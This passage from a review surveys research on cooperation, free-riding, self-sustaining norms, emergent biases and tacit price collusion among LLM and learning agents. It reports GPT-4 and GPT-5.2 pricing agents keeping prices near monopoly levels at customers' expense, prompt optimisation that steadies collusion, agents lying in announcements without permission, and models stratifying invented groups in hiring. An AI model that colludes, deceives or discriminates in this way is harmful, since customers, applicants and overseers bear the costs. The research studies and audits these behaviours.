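The evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. o3-mini never free-rode at medium effort, and two of the worst figures come from single runs. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, and all of them date from 2024 or early 2025. But o1-mini's written justifications show how reasoning can lead to free-riding. In the group without sanctions, it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is correct, and because the experiment reshuffled the players' labels every round, no player could gain or lose a reputation.

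In a fishery, by contrast, a selfish agent that plans ahead has a reason to limit its catch. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, lasted longest in Gupta and colleagues' lake with a fast-growing fish stock. Whether reasoning protects a shared resource probably depends on how closely long-run self-interest matches the common good.

### Selection in the donor game

Free-riding can also spread when no individual agent changes its strategy, because users replace agents that earn little. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied this with the donor game. In each round, one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so donors benefit from giving only if third parties reward them later. Donors therefore see what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner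 had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

Twelve agents, all running the same model, played 12 rounds of a game in which they could donate resources to each other. The six richest survived to the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell slightly among GPT-4o agents. The pattern held whether recipients got 1.5 or 3 times what donors gave up.

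Even among Claude agents, cooperation depended on how much the first generation gave. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of their resources in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44 and 47 percent in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a society ends in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to locate one.

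Selection may not have caused the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so a tendency to make advice more generous when rewriting it could have produced the same trend. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in its own experiment with a neutral control, a run in which strategies are inherited and vary without selection.

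### Hundreds of users who copy success

Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to large groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude, using four synonyms for each, such as "opportunistic" and "altruistic". Each model first described a strategy in plain language and then translated it into code. The models wrote 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

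Two of the three games, the public goods game and the Collective Risk Dilemma, were introduced with the definition of a degenerate equilibrium. The third is a common-pool game, in which n agents harvest a stock S. A restrained agent takes S/(2n) per round and an intensive one takes S/n. If all agents are restrained, half the stock remains and regrows completely. If all harvest intensively, nothing remains and every later payoff is zero. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and each strategy receives the number of other agents that cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

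The simulation then follows 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. A generation runs as follows:

1. Users play in random groups of 4 or of 64 until everyone has taken part in four games.
2. Each user i looks at one random other user j and may copy j's model and attitude.
3. Each user's model and attitude may also change at random, with a probability of 0.25 percent each.
4. Anyone whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy of the matching type.

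The probability of copying in step 2 is

p(i copies j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))),

where π_i and π_j are the two users' total payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. In the main experiment β is 1. A user then copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer who is ahead by 0.1 in 52.5 percent of cases, and a peer who is ahead by the maximum of 1 in 73 percent. The bias towards success is mild, but it operates in every one of 2,000 generations. Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times for each game and group size and averaged the last 100 generations:

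| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Random copying and random changes alone would leave half the users collective on average. Selection therefore worked against collective users in five of the six cases, including two of the three with small groups. In the Collective Risk Dilemma with groups of 64, efficiency was 23 percent, about what universal defection yields, and four fifths of the users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies.

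The highest efficiency, 91 percent in the common-pool game, is due as much to one model, Gemini, as to public spirit. Gemini ended up with 84 percent of the users, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and in groups of 4 even its selfish strategies preserved the stock. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, Gemini's selfish strategies took over 87 percent of the population and efficiency rose to 94 percent.

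Stronger selection lowered efficiency in the public goods game. As selection strength β rose from 0.25 to 4, efficiency fell from 71 to 49 percent in groups of 4 and from 19 to 1 percent in groups of 64. Large groups did worse than small ones at every selection strength and in every game. But the simulated users cared only about payoffs, with no product loyalty or switching costs. Their agents could not communicate or single out another agent for punishment, and strategies could not change after deployment. The results therefore indicate where imitation pushes a population when nothing opposes it, and Willis and colleagues do not offer them as a forecast.

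### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. Some small groups will by chance contain only collective users. These groups earn much more than the rest, and their members' choices spread. If 40 percent of users are collective, a collective user in a group of 4 has a 6.4 percent chance of having only collective partners. In a group of 64, that chance is about 1 in 10²⁵.

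Luck in group assignment cannot be the whole explanation, because selfish users are just as likely to be grouped with generous partners. In the public goods game, defecting gains an agent 0.5 per round in groups of 4 and 0.97 in groups of 64, so the temptation to defect is weaker in small groups but still present. Willis and colleagues also ran the simulation with 16 games per generation instead of 4, which evens out the luck. Efficiency in groups of 4 fell only from 65 to 63 percent.

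A single agent's influence on its group probably matters more. Suppose three players contribute as long as everybody else did so in the previous round. A fourth player who also contributes earns 2 per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. One who defects from the start earns 2.5 once and then 1 per round, or 21.5. In four-player tests, Gemini's collective strategies came close to the three players' rule. Among 64 players, the same rule would be useless because one defector would end all cooperation. More tolerant rules can keep cooperation going, but they also let a free-rider benefit from the others' contributions.

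The damage one harvester does to the resource also shrinks as the group grows. In the common-pool game, one intensive harvester lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent among three restrained harvesters but by less than 1 percent among 63, so the others in the larger group have little to react to.

### Populations that keep cooperating

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found that selection usually favoured cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between pairs. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes in response to three styles of prompt. Agents with higher payoffs then multiplied in a population of 12 until one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times per condition.

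From an equal start, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, neutral strategies, which cooperate almost as much, won slightly more often. Aggressive strategies won between 2 and 27 percent of runs, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

When 8 of the 12 agents started out aggressive and the simulation reversed a tenth of all moves at random, aggression won up to 77 percent of runs. With that start, it would have won 67 percent by chance, and it exceeded this figure in only 3 of the 12 combinations. With the same start but no reversals, aggression stayed below 67 percent in all 12. The reversals therefore mostly removed cooperation's advantage and seldom gave aggression one.

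Zúñiga Bolívar sees an apparent conflict between his results and those of Willis and colleagues, who he says found that newer models worsen outcomes. The current version of their paper contains no such comparison, and the difference in group size explains much of the apparent conflict. In a pair, each player knows exactly who defected and can retaliate over 1,000 rounds. With the plainest prompt, two of GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points each per round against each other, while an aggressive strategy earned only 1.08 against a cooperative one. *Not a Monolith* (2026) points out a weakness in work of this type that both studies share. If each company's own model turns its strategies into code, differences in coding skill can look like differences in willingness to cooperate.

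In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), models chose every move themselves and also cooperated a great deal, though much of that cooperation served no purpose. In this version of the Collective Risk Dilemma, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their savings with probability p. If every player contributes an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

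Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 contributed far more, and its groups kept contributing after they had reached the target. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect against. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target half the time at a risk of 90 percent and never at 10 percent.

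Part of this generosity came from the prompt, which never stated a personal goal. Its moral tone mattered much less. When Huynh and colleagues replaced moral phrases, such as what the group "must" achieve, with neutral ones, most models still contributed at zero risk. Once the prompt also stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk dropped from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, but both still contributed about 20 at a risk of 10 percent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed clearly less at 10 percent risk (7.7 units) than at 90 percent (20.1).

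Habitual generosity can be fragile in groups that mix different models. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Most of the models also paid less when their group had more Grok agents, free-riding on Grok's overpayment.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread by payoff-biased imitation. In a population of six, where everyone belongs to the same group, Qwen spread, because whoever contributes least within a group keeps most. At 90 percent risk, populations selected in this way reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, Gemini spread at moderate and high risk, because agents could now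 compare themselves with members of other groups, and those in groups that Qwen had ruined did worse. Small groups therefore help cooperation only when agents can imitate members of many other groups.

### What punishment, communication and reputation change

Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations need institutions to support cooperation. Most experiments with such institutions on language models used a dozen agents or fewer, so the institutions' effect in groups of 64 is unknown.

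Communication has the most consistent record of protecting shared resources. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that survived most often, and overuse of the resource rose by 22 percent. Most of the conversations had settled on limits at or below the sustainable catch. Gupta and colleagues replaced discussion with a vote, in which agents propose group rules and choose one. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from their peers' results lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only learn from their peers and 27.1 for groups that could only vote. Among agents that began with selfish maxims, groups that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds, sometimes longer than groups with both voting and social learning. Agents that watch successful peers may pick up the habits of those currently overfishing, which is the same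 process that spread selfishness among Willis and colleagues' simulated users.

Agents can also use talk to mislead. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can attack one another, seize industrial capacity and announce their next attacks. Announcements lowered the risk of extinction, but the agents sometimes lied in them without permission.

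Punishment has had mixed effects. Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer, GPT-4o agents hardly changed, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became much poorer because they punished in 14 percent of encounters, compared with only 0.06 percent for the Claude agents. Either the threat of punishment was enough to help the Claude agents, or their improvement was partly chance, which is possible with five runs.

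In Piedrahita and colleagues' game, players could spend one token to give another player one token or to take away three. Humans in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every language model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed as much as people did, so cooperation among these models did not depend on deterrence. By contrast, in Gupta and colleagues' simulations with simple rule-based agents, cooperation collapsed faster once punishment stopped.

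Reputation encourages generosity by leading third parties to reward it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among self-interested agents, notes that they will give only if their community develops this indirect reciprocity. The simplest rule is to help those who have helped others. It can resist free-riders if qb > c, where b is the benefit of a gift, c is its cost and q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. When gifts are worth twice their cost, as in Vallinder and Hughes's game, donors must know the record more than half the time.

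Under the simple rule, agents who help everybody earn just as much as those who check records. If these unconditional helpers multiply, nobody withholds help from free-riders any more, and free-riding becomes advantageous again. A more robust rule treats a refusal to help a free-rider as justified, but a donor who applies it has to know whom the recipient refused to help. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the visible history from three steps to one, cooperation among Claude agents still grew, but by less, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared.

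## Unfair or pointless norms that sustain themselves

Some norms last because anyone who breaks them alone loses, even when the norm benefits only one group or nobody. For example, if employers expect women to accept lower pay for the same work, a woman who holds out for equal pay may not get the job. This differs from free-riding, where a person gains by breaking a rule that others keep.

### A bargaining game with meaningless tags

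*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed how such a norm can arise among agents that start out equal. Two agents meet, and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of a piece of property. If the demands add up to 100 percent or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
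|---|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent demands 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Agent demands 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises: both demand 50, or one demands 70 and the other 30, either way round.

Each agent remembers what its last m partners demanded and expects the next partner to make each demand with the same frequency. If p₃₀ and p₇₀ are the remembered shares of demands for 30 and 70, then demanding 30 earns 30 for certain, demanding 50 earns 50(1 − p₇₀) on average, and demanding 70 earns 70p₃₀ on average. The agent chooses the demand that earns the most by this calculation, except that with a small probability ε it chooses at random.

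Without tags, such a society tends towards either equal shares or constant conflict. In one run with 100 agents, a memory of ten and ε = 0.2, nearly everyone was demanding 50 after 80 periods, an average of 80 bargains per agent. From a different start, the agents alternated between demanding 70 and demanding 30. An agent that has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one, because it would get nothing from an opponent demanding 70, and could get 70 instead of 50 from an opponent demanding 30. Two agents that both demand 70 get nothing, and two that both demand 30 leave 40 percent unclaimed. The average share was about 25, half of what equal sharing gives, and this conflict lasted more than a billion periods.

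Axtell and colleagues then gave half the agents a dark tag and half a light one. The tag has no bearing on what an agent can do, but agents now remember dark and light partners separately. Four runs with 50 agents of each kind, a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2 differed only in their starting conditions, and within 260 periods they had reached four different outcomes:

- Agents shared almost equally with everyone.
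- Dark and light agents shared equally with each other, but light agents fought among themselves.
- Agents shared equally within each group, but dark agents took 70 from light agents and left them 30.
- Dark agents took 70 from light agents and shared equally among themselves, while light agents fought one another.

A 70/30 split wastes nothing, so its welfare efficiency is 1, the same as for equal shares. It is degenerate because one group gets 20 more than an equal share at the other's expense, and nobody designed the split. When the light agents also fight among themselves, the society is inefficient as well as unfair.

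No light agent can end this arrangement alone. A light agent that demands 50 from a dark agent demanding 70 gets nothing instead of 30. Dark agents remember light agents giving way, so they have no reason to demand less. Given the payoffs, a dark agent would lower its demand to 50 if more than two sevenths (about 29 percent) of the light agents it remembered had demanded 50 and the rest 30. But when ε is 0.2, random demands produce a 50 only one time in 15, and light agents who deliberately demand 50 earn nothing from dark agents until enough others do the same.

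Equal shares are harder to upset, since an agent stops demanding 50 only when more than 40 percent of its remembered partners demanded something else. Axtell and colleagues show mathematically that equality prevails in the very long run if errors are rare, memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length. But ten untagged agents with ε = 0.1 and a memory of 13 partners took more than 100,000 periods on average to escape from constant conflict, and the wait grows exponentially with both memory and population size. Class systems last even longer, and with ten agents of each kind they ended too rarely for Axtell and colleagues to measure their duration. Change may come faster if agents deal mainly with their neighbours, because a few of them can then switch together.

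### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

The bargaining norm needs no enforcers, since an agent that breaks it automatically loses its share. Agents would normally abandon a norm that leaves them worse off each time they follow it, such as a useless ritual, unless others punished them for abandoning it. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishment can stabilise such a norm whether or not it benefits the group. Its examples include wearing a tie and eating the brains of dead relatives.

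Suppose ten agents each lose 1 point per round by performing a ritual that helps nobody. If an agent skips it, each of the other nine gives up 0.2 points to fine that agent 0.5. Skipping the ritual saves 1 point but leads to 4.5 points in fines, so everyone performs it, and would do so whether or not it was useful.

But punishers need a reason to punish. They provide a public good, so agents who follow the norm but leave the punishing to others can exploit them (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). Boyd and Richerson's solution is for agents to also punish those who fail to punish. In the example, an agent that refuses to fine a violator then saves 0.2 but loses 4.5. Once everyone complies, nobody loses anything to punishment, but all ten agents still lose 1 per round to the ritual.

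The same ten agents could also live without the ritual. If only one or two of them imposed fines, the others would lose at most 1 by skipping it, no more than they would lose by performing it. With three enforcers, they would lose 1.5 by skipping it, so performing it would be the better choice. Punishment is therefore a better explanation of why a pointless norm lasts than of how it begins.

### When a pointless rule helps agents learn

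Pointless rules can also be useful. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained groups of eight reinforcement learners to gather berries. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one kind is poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which kind is poisonous.

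Agents could zap one another with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some runs, certain berries were taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, and whoever zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compared a world without taboos, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

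The taboo on the poisonous berry raised the group's total earnings despite the losses from punishment, because agents learn more easily from immediate punishment than from the poison's delayed harm. Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further because it gave agents more practice at punishing violations. That skill works for every taboo, whereas each agent must learn separately which berries to avoid. Better enforcement then helped agents learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

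This benefit comes from learning, so it may not last. Once agents reliably enforce the important rule, extra practice helps little, but every punishment of a violator still causes a net loss of 20 points. A rule that helped at first could then become a burden. The experiment also cannot show that agents invent pointless rules, because Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them.

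### Naming conventions among language models

LLM agents can develop conventions without anyone choosing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters, and each gains 100 points if they match or loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its prompt does not mention a wider population. With three of the four models, the population agreed on a single letter by round 15, while Llama-2-70B took longer. Agreement also emerged among 200 agents and with 26 letters.

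All the letters carried the same reward, but some became the convention far more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with two letters, Q and M. Agents running Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

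The difference appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8 percent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time across the most likely memories. M then produced more matches, which gave agents more reason to choose it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly an established convention holds by adding agents that always played the other letter. In a Llama-3-70B population, 2 percent of such agents were enough to overturn the weaker convention, while one Llama-2-70B convention held until they made up 67 percent. Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned their weaker convention even when no such agents were added. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that a norm will last, as with the near-unanimous votes of one simulated town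 or teams of agents that conform on a shared task.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Interaction sometimes created a preference, sometimes strengthened one that individual agents already had, and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

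Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to settle on either "White" or "African", they chose "African" in 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. In small groups, the outcome depends on which word gets an early lead by chance, but in large groups these chance effects average out and the models' slight asymmetries determine the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on one agent, or even on 24, can therefore miss a bias that is certain to appear in a large deployment.

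These conventions are not degenerate, because each agent earns the same whichever word the population adopts. Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcomes are desirable. They studied only populations in which all agents run the same model and any two can meet. Such a convention would become unfair if the chosen label determined who received a job or a loan.

### How models form new group biases

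Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied a case in which group labels do affect who gets which job. A model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds it fills one vacancy from four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It is then told whether the hire succeeded. The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

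Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group was in particular job classes. Their stratification index is 2 minus the entropy, in bits, of a group's distribution over the four classes, averaged over groups and runs. It is 0 if every group is spread evenly, 1 if each group is split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group gets only one class. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires are never spread perfectly evenly.

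| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors, although they did better on a standard test of bias in single answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. For most of them, which group ended up in each kind of job varied between runs about as much as it did for people, which suggests that the stratification came from chance early successes rather than prejudices learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers varied much less, so a fixed preference, perhaps for certain names, may explain part of its high score.

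The likely cause is too little exploration. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, as happens nine times out of ten, the model keeps hiring Tufa doctors and gets little evidence that the others would do just as well. Any way of choosing yields 36 successful hires on average, so the results give the model no reason to change. Only one agent makes choices here, so the pattern is not yet a social equilibrium, but like the 70/30 split, it is unfair without being inefficient.

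Wu and colleagues tried a range of remedies:

| Change | Effect on stratification |
|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Slight fall in most models, often not statistically significant |
| More random output (temperature of 1.5) | No significant fall in three of four models |
| Success rate of 10 percent for every job | GPT-4o came close to random assignment |
| Estimated real success rates, from 6 to 87 percent | GPT-4o still scored 0.60 to 0.82 |
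| Applicants' age and education shown, in a refugee placement task | Index fell by 0.70 on average |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape shown, in the same task | Index fell by 0.42 on average |
| Appeals to fairness, equality or a shared norm of diversity | Helped in some cases, but much less than a bonus |
| Bonus for variety in hiring | Most models fell below random assignment |

The bonus was 1/(1 + k) points, where k is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. With ten vacancies in each class, always hiring the same group for a class earns about 12 bonus points over the whole game, while spreading the hires evenly earns about 27. Repeating an early success, which carried no penalty before, now lowers the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased despite the bonus. Such a bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires where groups actually differ in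 their chances of success, for instance because of education.

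## Collusion between pricing agents

Sellers collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level. Unlike free-riders, colluding agents cooperate well with one another, and they gain from it while customers outside the group lose. The outcome therefore counts as degenerate only if the measure of welfare includes the customers' losses.

Sellers that explicitly agree on prices form a cartel. Tacit collusion keeps prices above the competitive level without such an agreement, for example because each seller expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. The competitive level here is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round, which can be well above cost when there are few sellers.

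### When a high price is stable

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one period, after which both compete and earn 6 per period forever. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the high price is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price is therefore stable if

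discount factor ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

In the example, this is (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56. With a discount factor of 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and undercutting 24. With 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and undercutting 21.

The condition is harder to meet if sellers are slow to notice a price cut. If the undercutting seller earns 15 for two periods before the other reacts, δ² must be at least 5/9, so the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.75. More sellers also make collusion harder. Suppose n sellers of identical goods split the profit equally when they collude, a seller that undercuts the others takes all of it, and they earn nothing when they compete. Then δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

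Even when the condition holds, collusion is not guaranteed, because competing in every period is also an equilibrium. A known final period removes the threat that supports a high price. As Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, a rational seller undercuts in the last period because nobody can retaliate afterwards. The other sellers anticipate this and undercut in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

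### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each price brings in each situation. The programs eventually kept prices above the competitive level and responded to price cuts with several periods of lower prices, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real sellers would use them.

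Language models need no such training to collude. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents each sell one product for 300 periods. After every period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate and did not know the demand formula or that their competitor was a program. The researchers instructed them to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

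Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the goal, while the second pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods, with a production cost of 1 per unit.

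| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt about selling more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt about profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Under the study's demand formula, when the two sellers move from the Nash price to the monopoly price, they together earn about 23 more per period, but their customers lose about 39.

Fish and colleagues also told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive. Prices barely changed. This is consistent with the stability condition, because the instruction did not say how much less later profit was worth. A seller whose competitor charges the monopoly price of 1.92 can earn the most in a single period, 41.2, by charging about 1.66. Given this figure and the profits in the table, the condition requires a discount factor of only about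 0.39, so even a fairly impatient seller has reason to keep its price high.

When one agent used the prompt about profit and the other used the prompt about selling more, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the agent with the prompt about selling more charged less and earned more, so sellers can earn less by using a prompt that favours high prices.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents compete for 30 periods in each of four markets. Another model then read the records and rewrote the agents' shared prompt, and this process ran for three rounds. The agents' combined profit did not change significantly, but each agent's profit moved closer to its monopoly benchmark. The same pattern appeared in four new markets. The final prompt advised agents to avoid ties and price clearly but moderately below the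 competitor.

The optimisation therefore made collusion steadier without making it more profitable overall. Its objective was the agents' combined profit, which a cartel would also maximise. Tian's result is most relevant when one company supplies pricing software to competing sellers, since a seller that optimises its own prompt has less reason to protect a competitor's profit.

### Whether fear of retaliation keeps prices high

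High prices may have causes other than a strategy of punishing price cuts. Agents may not yet have discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites Abada and Lambin (2023), whose work suggests that some patterns that look like collusion reflect imperfect exploration. Prices are also higher when there are few competitors, even without collusion. In Fish and colleagues' market, the Nash price is 1.47 with two sellers but would be about 1.31 with five. Prompt wording can also affect prices, as the two prompts showed.

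The number of competitors cannot explain Fish and colleagues' result, because they compared prices with the Nash price for two sellers. Slow learning is harder to rule out. GPT-4 found nearly the best price within 100 periods when it was the only seller, but the best price is harder to find when a competitor's price keeps changing.

Some evidence points to fear of retaliation. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Each change was only about 5 percent of the monopoly's markup over cost.

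The agents also responded to each other's prices, but weakly. With the prompt about profit, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its competitor had cut in the previous period. With the prompt about selling more, it lowered its price by only 0.02. At the higher rate, a cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would reduce the competitor's next price by less than 0.03, and the reaction would then fade, so the undercutting seller would lose less from the retaliation than it had gained. These estimates therefore do not show that retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, although agents may react more strongly to a large cut than to the ordinary price movements used in the estimates.

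A direct test is to force one price cut and watch the response:

1. Let the agents settle on high prices, then save the state of the simulation.
2. For one period, replace one agent's price with the lower price that would earn it the most in that period.
3. Let both agents choose freely again, and compare their prices with those in runs that continue from the saved state without the cut.

If the competitor responds to an undercut by lowering its own price for a while, and both agents then return to the high price, the agents are punishing deviation. The punishment supports the high price if the undercutting agent loses more from it than it gained by undercutting. If the competitor does not react, undercutting is profitable and the agents have failed to discover this.

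Prices that fall and never recover are harder to interpret. The competitor may be punishing the cut permanently, as in the example with profits of 15, 10 and 6, or the disturbance may have led both agents to explore and find better prices. A forced price increase of the same size can help distinguish the two. If prices also fall after an increase, punishment is an unlikely explanation.

The test is easy to run on simulated agents, because researchers can reset them to any earlier point. In real markets, such as petrol or rental housing, regulators usually have to rely on statistical audits of past prices instead.

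### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by each leaving part of the market to the other. Lin and colleagues studied this in a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities and the total supply determines the price. Two agents running the same model could each make two products. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total number of units supplied. One firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the game would last 50 rounds.

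In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product. The customers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, fell to about 73 percent of its Nash equilibrium level. This corresponds to a price of about 69, compared with 63 in the Nash equilibrium and 70 under a monopoly.

Agents never returned to a market they had left. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents understood returning would provoke retaliation, but returning would also have gained them little. A firm that supplies the monopoly quantity of 60 units of its cheaper product earns 1,800 per round. Selling in the other market would add at most 200, from 20 units. An agent could easily overlook this gain and stay out without considering retaliation. Forcing one firm to re-enter for a round would test the retaliation explanation in the same way as a forced price cut.

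Firms can divide a market without harming customers. Lin and colleagues found that many of the six models they tested divided the market, but only a few held back enough output to hurt customers. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, earlier runs with older models often settled with one firm supplying about 80 units and the other about 5. That total of 85 units gives a price of 57.5, below the Nash equilibrium price.

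### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message one another with ten in which they could not. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. Every agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. If a buyer's bid was at least as high as a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two.

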